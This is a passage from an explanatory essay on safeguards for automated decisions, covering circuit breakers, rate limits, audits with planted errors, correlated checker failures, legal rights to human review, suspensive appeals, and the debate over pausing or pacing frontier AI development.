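| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, prices closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The exchanges designed the halts to give people time to think, and a pandemic was a good reason for shares to lose value, so the lower closing prices don't mean the halts failed. Volatility after the halts is a better test, and the Working Group found that it fell quickly each time, to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. The group concluded that the circuit breaker had worked as intended and apparently done no harm.

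The exchanges were judging their own rule, however, and wild price movements often die down on their own. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to isolate the effect of the halts by comparing how different groups of trades changed over the same period. It found that prices became more erratic in the first few minutes after trading resumed, and the gap between offers to buy and offers to sell widened. But trading volume rose, investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, and the overall effect was to steady the market.

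Critics also worry that a limit everyone knows about can cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) describes their argument that nervous investors will rush to sell before a halt stops them. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent move and for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. Within four trading days the market had hit both limits twice, and the authorities suspended the rule. Because the two limits were so close, investors had a strong reason to sell quickly after the first halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that before the American halts, prices fell faster as they approached the limit, which fits the critics' theory, but it cautioned that it was hard to tell what would have happened without the breaker.

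Even a well-rehearsed halt did not stop all trading at once. The stock exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades the related futures, relied on a conference call and a manual switch, and stopped about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in that time, and the options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 late trades. In a later rule proposal filed with the SEC, one exchange committed to joining every industry-wide test of the circuit breaker and helping write a report after any future halt.

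A benefits office would have to choose its own number to watch. Suppose its program normally refuses 10,000 of 100,000 claims a day, and chance alone usually moves that figure by about 100. If a new fault causes another 450 wrongful refusals a day, a breaker set at 300 above normal would trip on the first day, but one set at 500 probably would not. Neither would catch a fault present from the start, because the office would have counted the wrongful refusals as normal. Robodebt averaged people's incomes from the beginning, so there was no sudden rise to detect.

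### Slowing the program down

A rate limit applies every day, whether or not anything looks wrong. If the benefits office limits its program to 720 fraud accusations a day, the most its 20 reviewers can properly check, the reviewers can read every accusation before it goes out.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, explains why hiring more reviewers may not be an adequate substitute. If the work grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers gives them only 2.6 more years before they fall behind. A permanent 95 per cent cut in the work gives them 11.4 more years. Limiting growth is more effective, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left, and stopping growth keeps reviewers from falling behind at all.

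Naito writes about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which anyone can send work to. In December 2025 the Japanese patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press attributed the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito proposes that such institutions estimate the work in each submission from things they can count, such as pages and claims, and make people wait if they exceed a cap. In a simulation, this typically gave institutions three more years than strengthening review alone. But Naito assumed the inputs rather than measuring them, and in most runs the advantage disappeared if the effect of the cap wore off within about six years.

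The case for a cap depends partly on who has to wait. Capping benefit claims would make claimants suffer for the agency's lack of staff, while capping accusations would mainly inconvenience the agency that wants to make them.

An agency can also introduce a program in stages. Suppose an agency that handles 100,000 claims a day gives the program 1 per cent of them, chosen at random, and officials decide the rest as before. If a fault affects 2 per cent of the program's decisions and staff take ten days to find it, the program makes 200 wrong decisions instead of the 20,000 it would have made if it had decided every claim.

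The agency then needs a rule for when to expand. If staff correctly check 1,000 of the program's decisions and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 0.3 per cent. At full volume that could still mean nearly 300 wrong decisions a day. Some faults also appear only after the trial ends. A false debt notice may look correct until the recipient finds her old payslips six months later, by which time the program may be handling every case. And a small trial won't reveal feedback that begins only when many systems react to one another.

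A delay before irreversible action lets the program decide at full speed but postpones the effect. A benefits office might write to people 28 days before it cuts their payments, or a bank might hold an unusually large transfer overnight. The delay helps only if somebody uses the time. A claimant who is in hospital and never opens the letter still loses the money, only four weeks later. The office could require an official to speak to her before the cut takes effect, but those conversations would leave less time for reviewing other decisions.

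### Random audits and planted errors

Reviewers who can't read every decision can examine a random sample. Suppose they check 720 of the day's 100,000 decisions, and a fault affects 0.5 per cent of cases, or 500 people. Each decision in the sample has a 0.995 chance of being free of the fault, so the chance that all 720 are free of it is 0.995 to the power of 720, or about 3 per cent. The sample therefore has about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one faulty decision.

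The reviewers still have to notice it. If they notice only one wrong case in seven, which is about as often as testers refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, each sampled decision has only a 1 in 1,400 chance of exposing the fault. Over 720 decisions, the chance that they notice at least one mistake falls to about 40 per cent. For rarer faults the odds are much worse:

| Share of cases affected | Wrong decisions a day | Chance the sample includes one | Chance reviewers notice one |
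|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | Almost 100% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 97% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 51% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 7% | 1% |

Repeating the audit for five days raises the reviewers' chance of noticing at least one case of the 0.5 per cent fault to 92 per cent. By then the program has made 2,500 wrong decisions, and on average the reviewers have noticed two or three of them. If the agency corrects only those files, almost everyone affected remains without redress. To help the others, staff have to work out what the noticed cases have in common, search the records for every decision with the same feature and reopen them all without waiting for complaints.

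These figures apply only if reviewers miss mistakes at random. If they miss this mistake because the evidence isn't in the file, they will miss it every day, and checking a larger sample won't help.

An agency can improve its chances of catching mistakes by sampling the kinds of decisions where it expects harm. If all 500 mistakes are wrongful refusals, and the program refuses 10,000 people a day, then 720 randomly chosen refusals will include about 36 of the mistakes. Reviewers who notice one in seven of the mistakes they see would have a 99 per cent chance of spotting at least one on the first day. They would need a separate sample of approvals to find wrongful approvals.

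Managers can find out what share of mistakes their reviewers miss by planting some. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. A benefits office could put 20 altered files a day into the reviewers' queue, with a safeguard to stop the false decisions from taking effect. If the reviewers caught 14 of the 100 files planted over five days, their true catch rate would probably be between 8 and 22 per cent.

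The managers could then use the audit to estimate the total number of mistakes. If reviewers found three real mistakes in 3,600 files and caught one in seven of the planted ones, the files probably contained about 21 real mistakes. But this works only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and the test can't include kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of.

### Automated reviewers

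A second program can check every decision, which no team of people could do at this volume. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 competition, held by the American defence research agency DARPA, that barred people from helping the competing systems. The finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in software, and 18 real ones that nobody had known about.

How much protection a second program adds depends on whether its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose a benefits program gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong, and a checking program misses 10 per cent of errors. It is tempting to multiply the two figures and expect 0.2 per cent of decisions, or 200 in 100,000, to be wrong and escape the check. But if both programs struggle with complicated claims, many more will escape:

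| Claims | Number | Program wrong | Checker misses the error | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90,000 | 1% | 5% | 45 |
| Complicated | 10,000 | 11% | 55% | 605 |
| All | 100,000 | 2% | 10% | 650 |

The overall error and miss rates are the same as before, but the number of escaped errors has more than tripled. (The 10 per cent miss rate is what a manager would measure by planting errors evenly across all claims.) Let *b* be the program's chance of making an error in a particular case, and *t* the checker's chance of missing it. Ghanem, building on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee, gives the escape rate as:

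average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance measures how much the two chances rise and fall together from case to case. Here the first part is 0.2 per cent and the covariance adds 0.45 per cent.

This can happen even if the programs have nothing in common except the difficulty of the work. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to do the same job, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Sharing a language model is likely to make the overlap worse, because a model that tends to make a certain mistake also tends to accept it. A checker from another supplier may have the same weakness.

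Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by dividing the checker's miss rate on the program's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. A result of 1 means the program and the checker fail independently. In the example, the checker misses 650 of the program's 2,000 errors (32.5 per cent) and 10 per cent of the planted ones, which gives 3.25. An agency that knew only the 10 per cent figure would badly overestimate how many of the program's errors the checker catches.

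A checker that works differently from the first program is more likely to catch what it misses. For example, a simple rule that compares each payment with the claimant's payslips could catch a number that a language model had misread. Human reviewers who decide before they see the program's answer could also catch such errors.

An automated reviewer that checked Robodebt's debts against the scheme's own rule would have approved every one. This is one reason Ghanem wants people to keep the authority to decide what a system should do, responsibility for its results, and the power to shut it down.

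### Making one person responsible for a batch

Romanchuk and Bondar proposed making someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions, instead of having people sign thousands they haven't read. Suppose one official is responsible for each day's 100,000 benefit decisions. Before they take effect, she checks whether refusals have risen since last week, what the audit found and how many planted errors the reviewers caught. She can release the batch or hold it, and if a fault is found later, she can reverse the decisions it affected. One person can do this job in a day, provided the agency keeps good enough records to undo a batch.

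Human review may come too late to affect the most important choices. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that officials who check a system's output often have no say in the goals its designers set. He imagines a city whose software sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra officers record more incidents, so the software sends still more police. No single decision is clearly wrong, so an official who checked each day's batch might never find a reason to hold one back.

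Santoro proposes setting limits, before the system starts work, on what it may try to achieve, which data it may use, which cases must go to a person and how far its performance can decline before somebody shuts it down. He also separates administrative mistakes, such as using poor data, from political ones, such as never deciding how to weigh fairness against efficiency. The owner of a batch can correct the first kind but normally has no authority to settle the second.

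### Legal rights to human review

Even if an agency manages its batches well, a family that loses its income needs someone to examine its own case. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a limited right to this. Article 22 generally bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The ban should prevent harm without anyone having to ask, but once an exception applies, review normally comes after the decision and only for those who request it.

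An organisation might try to avoid the ban by having a person sign the result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The ruling covers much of the software that determines outcomes in practice. But the court didn't say how strong the reliance must be, so a bank whose staff overrule one score in ten can still argue that people are deciding.

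In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could also call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argued on this basis that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. For example, a lender that advertises loans in ten seconds could easily argue that it needs automated decisions to offer them.

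The Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, appears to have accepted only part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council version that seemed to keep the existing structure of Article 22. But a June draft, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still allowed an organisation to automate a decision under the contract exception even when a person could make it. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks will start once the European Parliament has its own position. The original Article 22 therefore still applies.

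The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that make and use AI. Article 14 requires these companies to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor, override and stop them while they are in use. High-risk uses include many decisions about benefits, credit and jobs. Nobody has to request this oversight, and it could prevent harm. But the article sets no minimum review time per case, and Naito points out that such rules rest on the assumption that reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve.

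These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported in April that both the Council and Parliament wanted to postpone them, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU adopted the postponement on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a copy of Robodebt's income averaging would probably fall outside Article 14 even after 2027.

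The UK has already made a change similar to the one EDRi opposes. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with a general permission for automated decisions, but kept tighter restrictions on those that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision is exempt only if a person was meaningfully involved in making it, and an official who signs without reading should not count. Review usually happens after the decision, and only if the person affected asks for it.

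Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to requiring review before harm. It binds federal departments, but not companies or provincial governments. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels, based partly on how long the effects last and how easily the department could reverse them. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, whether or not anyone requests it. At the lower levels, the system can decide alone, and people who disagree must use whatever means of appeal the department offers. However, departments assess their own systems, and the person making the final decision can still sign it in a hurry.

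Australia has done less than might be expected after Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended a clear route to review, explanations in plain language, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted these proposals at least in principle and has consulted on a general legal framework. A privacy law passed in 2024 will require organisations, from 10 December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies that they use personal information in significant automated decisions, but it does not give people a right to human review. People can take many federal decisions to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an earlier tribunal in 2024, but only after the decision is made.

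| Law | When review comes | Who must ask |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually after the decision, if an exception to the ban applies | The person affected |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | During use, from December 2027 at the earliest | Nobody |
| UK Act of 2025 | Usually after the decision | The person affected |
| Canadian directive, two highest levels | Before the decision | Nobody |
| Canadian directive, lower levels | After the decision | The person affected |
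| Australian tribunal | After the decision | The person affected |

If people must ask for human review, most of those who receive a wrong decision may never do so, as described earlier. The right to review also depends on the office's capacity. If 2 per cent of the people affected by 100,000 daily decisions asked for human review, 2,000 requests would arrive each day at an office that could properly handle 720.

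### Appeals that suspend a decision

The harm someone suffers while waiting for an appeal ruling depends on whether the appeal suspends the decision. If a benefits office decides to stop a woman's payments and her appeal suspends that decision, she keeps receiving the money until the tribunal rules. If it doesn't, the payments stop at once, and she may receive the money months later, after she has fallen behind with the rent.

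Suppose 1,000 people appeal against losing $200 a week, the tribunal takes 20 weeks, and 300 of them should win. If the cuts take effect during the appeals, those 300 people go without $4,000 each, or $1.2 million in total. If the cuts are suspended until the tribunal rules, the agency pays $2.8 million to the 700 who were not entitled to it, and may recover little of that. Suspending the cuts is better if a dollar wrongly withheld does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a dollar wrongly paid, which is quite likely for people who live on the payment and less likely for people with savings.

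In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they stop welfare payments, because a recipient may have nothing to live on while she waits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. Those benefits did not depend on financial need, and the decisions relied mainly on medical records. The court weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake, how far an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and what it would cost the government.

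Suspension also changes who bears the cost of delay. An agency that must keep paying during an appeal has a reason to hire enough people to hear appeals quickly, while one that has already stopped the payments saves money when the queue grows. But people with hopeless cases have more reason to appeal if doing so continues their payments, which lengthens the queue for everyone.

A new claimant whose claim is refused would need a temporary payment, because suspending the refusal still leaves her with no money. An ordinary suspensive appeal also doesn't help people who don't appeal. A stronger rule would suspend every decision made by the same method once a tribunal had found the method unlawful. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging while Robodebt was running, and under such a rule the first rejection could have suspended all the debts calculated by averaging until a higher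 court ruled.

### When delay does the harm

Limits on speed can harm people too. If a bank waited ten minutes for a person to check a suspicious payment, a thief would sometimes empty the account in that time. If a benefits office held all its decisions for 28 days, it would make 90,000 successful claimants a day wait four weeks for their money to protect a much smaller number of people. Halts can also be based on bad information. Naito recounts that in 2020 the World Health Organization paused part of a major drug trial because of a paper whose data nobody could verify.

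Anyone who defends a limit therefore has to count the people it delays as well as those it protects. The best reply is that an agency can set different limits for different decisions. Ghanem suggests basing a system's freedom to act on the consequences of a mistake, whether the mistake is reversible, how urgent the decision is, how easy it is to verify and whether an opponent might exploit the system. A bank can then block a payment in a fraction of a second, because it can release the money later the same day, but have a person review the case before it closes the customer's account. The benefits office can pay approved claims immediately and delay only its decisions to cut a payment.

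This reply depends on honest judgements about what is reversible. An agency that wants to move quickly may call a cut in home care reversible because it can restore the hours next month, although the patient can't get back the help she has missed. Someone outside the agency should probably make that judgement, or at least be able to overrule it.

Varying the limits helps least when a decision is both urgent and irreversible. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to respond to a missile, so there is no time for a waiting period, an audit or an appeal. The commander can restrict the automatic defences in advance, for instance by letting them fire at missiles but not at aircraft that might carry passengers. But that restriction won't stop them from firing at an airliner if they misclassify it as a missile.

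## The case for a government pause and assessment

A cap on fraud accusations or a restriction on a ship's missiles limits a system that someone has already decided to use. Some people want governments to stop earlier and assess how automation affects people and institutions before relying on it further. They call for a pause, which here means a temporary halt to developing a system, deploying it or using it for a particular purpose, with stated conditions for resuming. Proposals for a pause differ considerably, and a good argument for one may not support another.

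### Four proposals

A government can temporarily ban one use of a technology, whoever supplies the software. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN human rights chief, called on states to place moratoriums on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards were in place, according to UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021). Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Calls for Moratorium* explains that the report behind her call covered profiling and automated decision-making, so it deals directly with decisions about people.

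Some American cities had already restricted facial recognition. In 2019, San Francisco banned its departments, including the police, from using it. New Orleans restricted it in 2020, then in 2022 allowed the police to use it when investigating violent crimes. Most of these rules had no end date or conditions for resuming use, so they were bans that a later council could lift rather than pauses in the strict sense.

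A government can also halt a single system until somebody has assessed it. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes this for frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop certain work and notify other developers, who would pause related work. They would resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. An agency could apply the same rule to a fraud-detection program that failed an audit. The US government did something similar in June 2026, when it banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that the government had to use export control law because it had no law specific to AI safety.

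Slowing deployment across public services would affect many systems at once without banning any of them. For example, a government might let each department automate only one more kind of decision a year. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's criticism of the United Arab Emirates plan lends some support to this approach, since they object to treating speed of adoption as a measure of success. By contrast, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in 2026 and let deployment continue.

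The best-known proposal is to pause the development of more capable AI. It would do nothing about a scheme like Robodebt, which needed no AI model:

| Proposal | Example | Main concern | Effect on a scheme like Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban one use for a time | The UN call of 2021 | Automated decisions | Stops it, if the ban covers automated debt notices |
| Halt one system until somebody assesses it | The ban on two models in June 2026 | Either | Stops it |
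| Slow deployment across public services | Criticism of the UAE plan | Automated decisions | Delays it or limits how many people it reaches |
| Pause development of more capable AI | The open letter of 2023 | Frontier development | None |

### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter signed by more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months or longer, as Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* recounts, but the laboratories carried on training. In a passage that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the signatories also asked whether people should automate away all jobs, and argued that such decisions should not fall to "unelected tech leaders".

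In 2025, the institute issued another call, this time to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Over 50,000 people signed the call, which does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed.

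In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Their main worry was that AI would soon automate AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

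Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but that this "does not mean halting model training". He proposed that companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

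In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, and to let the government temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. These are short or conditional pauses by the definition used here, so he rejects a general stop but not every pause.

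### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a government pause rests on four premises:

1. Within decades, machines are acquiring skills that people have always had to learn for themselves.
2. Laws, schools and public agencies adapt more slowly.
3. Some of the effects are hard to reverse.
4. A pause would yield knowledge that could change what governments do.

Even if all four are true, the conclusion follows only if that knowledge is worth more than the benefits people lose in the meantime.

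Progress in programming is good evidence for the first premise. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that within four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) reports that in July more than 200 economists, researchers, executives and Nobel laureates signed a statement that the change could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Amodei sells these models, and the statement is a warning about the future, so neither establishes how many human skills machines have matched. A model that writes excellent code may still be poor at drawing out the facts from a frightened claimant. The premise also matters less for public decisions than it seems to, since a program can do great damage without copying any human skill.

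Scholars call the second premise the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The EU's AI Act, for example, became law in August 2024, but its postponed duties for high-risk systems still don't apply.

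But governments are not always slow. The ban on Anthropic's models took effect soon after concern about them arose, because officials found a power they could use. For years, the Australian government had the power to stop Robodebt but didn't want to, so more time would not have helped. Slow institutions may also waste a pause, because many parliaments need more than six months to pass a law.

The third premise is true of some effects and false of others. Australia cancelled its averaged debts in one decision, but it couldn't undo the months people spent worrying about them. An office that has lost its last experienced officials may need a decade to replace them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that the case for intervening can weaken with time even as the evidence improves. If thousands of firms use a stock trading tool with a hidden flaw, a regulator might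 prevent the harm by acting on a suspicion, but might have no effective measure left after waiting for proof. The paper also suggests that manual oversight may be ineffective at that scale, so regulators may need automated oversight despite its faults. A late response could therefore increase the reliance on automation that caused the concern.

Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter bears on the fourth premise. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own, so he thought studying them to make later ones safe would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

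*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the choice between pausing early and late. Safety knowledge loses value as models become more capable. Suppose half of it survives each step up in capability, the dangerous model is three steps away, and a pause yields 8 units of knowledge. Pausing now would leave developers with 1 unit when they reach that model, while pausing two steps later would leave them with 4, and perhaps more if stronger models make research more productive. But if they wait, they will build the models in between without that knowledge, and the later pause may itself be more dangerous because they will have a more hazardous model to contain. In the paper's analysis, postponing the pause is worthwhile only when stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge would have faded.

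That condition is a partial defence of Amodei's view of 2023. It matters much less for public services, where the knowledge lasts longer. Averaging a student's income over a year was misleading in 2015 and still is, however capable the latest model is.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The second and third premises resemble an argument that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his claim that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Collingridge added that by the time people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

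A benefits office that gives 1 per cent of its claims to a program can drop the program in an afternoon, because its officials still decide the other 99 per cent. At that stage the office has little reason to do so, since the program has not run long enough to show its faults. Fifteen years later, the faults may be obvious, but other departments' systems use the program's output and the office no longer has officials who could take over the claims.

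A pause keeps the program easy to change, because the office does not come to depend on it in the meantime, but it doesn't reveal the program's faults unless somebody can find them without using it. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of this dilemma. Regulators can keep their rules flexible and adapt them as they learn, or researchers can try to predict early on how people would live with the technology under different rules. Researchers could make such predictions during a pause, but the predictions might be wrong, and nobody could check them while the program was paused.

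Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insoluble, and he favoured arrangements that people could adapt to new evidence. The office could, for instance, keep some claims for officials to decide, or refuse any contract that would make it costly to leave the supplier. It could then still make changes fairly easily when the need became clear. This costs money every year, but people get the benefits of the program while the office learns about it.

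### What waiting is worth

*Metis AI* (2026) summarises two classic works in economics that offer a way to compare these choices. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently later has its own value, which ordinary calculations leave out. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended this in 1994 by treating such a decision as a financial option. Committing uses up the option, so the expected gain should be large enough to make up for losing it.

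Suppose a government is considering a system that would bring benefits worth 10 in its first year. After that year it turns out well, with a probability of 0.7, and brings a further 90, or it turns out badly, with a probability of 0.3, and does 150 worth of damage. If the government can't withdraw the system, deploying now is worth:

10 + (0.7 × 90) − (0.3 × 150) = 28

If the government waits a year, it loses the first 10. But if it learns during that year how the system would turn out, it can deploy only in the good case, which is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble a year later, worth 63 − 45 = 18. Waiting is much better than deploying now if it reveals the outcome, and worse if it doesn't.

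Easy withdrawal reverses the advice. If the government can deploy now, see how things go and switch the system off before the damage occurs, it gets the first 10 as well as the 63:

| | The government learns the outcome in time | It learns nothing in time |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, can't withdraw | 28 | 28 |
| Wait a year | 63 | 18 |
| Deploy now, can withdraw freely | 73 | 28 |

In practice, the year of waiting may not reveal the outcome, and withdrawing a system may involve some loss. Waiting is better than an irreversible deployment as long as the chance of learning the outcome is above about 22 per cent. If the system can be withdrawn, deploying now is still better than a wait that reveals the outcome as long as the loss, including any harm people suffer before the withdrawal, is below about 33.

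The length of the wait matters too. If the system brought in 10 a year until its outcome became clear, and that took five years, deploying now would be worth 50 + 18 = 68, more than the 63 from waiting. In this example, no pause longer than four and a half years is worthwhile, however much it reveals. If the damage were 500 instead of 150, deploying without that information would clearly be a bad choice, so the answer depends on numbers that nobody has for most real systems. The calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses. Taxpayers might receive the 90, while the 150 falls on people falsely accused of fraud.

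Agencies will tend to claim that withdrawal is easy. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to companies adopting AI, cites a warning that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if there is a credible right to choose later, a limit on the losses and a meaningful decision still to come. Robodebt was technically easy to switch off, but that did little to help the people who received debt notices while the government chose to keep it running.

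### Benefits forgone

A pause can also harm people. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, many people would die because of a long pause in development, though nobody could identify them.

Pausing public systems also does harm when they are more accurate than the people who would do the work instead. In the earlier example, officials made 100 mistakes a day in 2,000 decisions, and a program made 40. Having officials do the work during a six-month pause, or 125 working days, would cause 7,500 extra mistakes.

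A government can avoid some of the harm of a pause by stopping only the decisions that take something away from people, while programs continue to approve claims. A pause in training would also let doctors and researchers keep using existing models. But neither helps a patient who needs a treatment that only a better model would find. Supporters of a pause in development have to argue that the risk it averts is worse than that loss.

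### Competition and the American refusal

Objections about competition have so far had the most political force. In September 2026, a day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Donald Trump refused to slow AI development. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The Straits Times. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he was worried about losing America's lead over China and argued that winning would itself help address the risks. Mundo Now's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026) adds that he did not rule out safeguards, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium. The Chinese government has also rejected a slowdown.

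If one country stops developing advanced AI alone, others will continue. The country that stops loses its influence over how they build it, and may later need advanced AI to defend itself against theirs. Amodei accepts much of this argument, and wants to keep advanced chips from China while the democracies slow down.

The signatories of the July letter described the same pressure, writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would gain by cooperating. Suppose two countries each gain 3 if both slow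 down and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gains 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Each will race, so both will gain 1 instead of 3. If an agreement imposed a penalty of 2 on racing, and both countries believed it would be enforced, each would do better to slow down whatever the other did.

On this view, competition is a reason to start negotiating an agreement that both sides can check. State lawmakers made a similar argument about companies in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), saying that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But the dilemma exists only if both countries would be better off slowing together. Trump called the warnings "a hoax", and someone who believes that has no reason to want an agreement.

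In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz presses Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Someone who answers yes objects only to pausing alone, and a good treaty could change their mind. Those who would still oppose the pause must be relying on the benefits of AI, or on confidence that developers can build it safely, and should defend that position instead of talking about China.

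The argument that slowing frontier AI development would help China has little bearing on most automated decisions. China gains nothing if Michigan has an official check each accusation of fraud. A government that refuses to slow frontier development can still halt an automated benefits program, and its reasons for refusing don't justify leaving that program running.

### Enforcement and incumbents

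Training a frontier model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which makes it easier to police than most software. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years that would work by restricting these chips. Nautilus interviewed two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley. Manufacturers would switch from chips capable of training new frontier models to "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. People could keep using AI while its development stopped. Governments would still have to control the training chips already in data centres, and every country with an advanced chip industry would have to take part.

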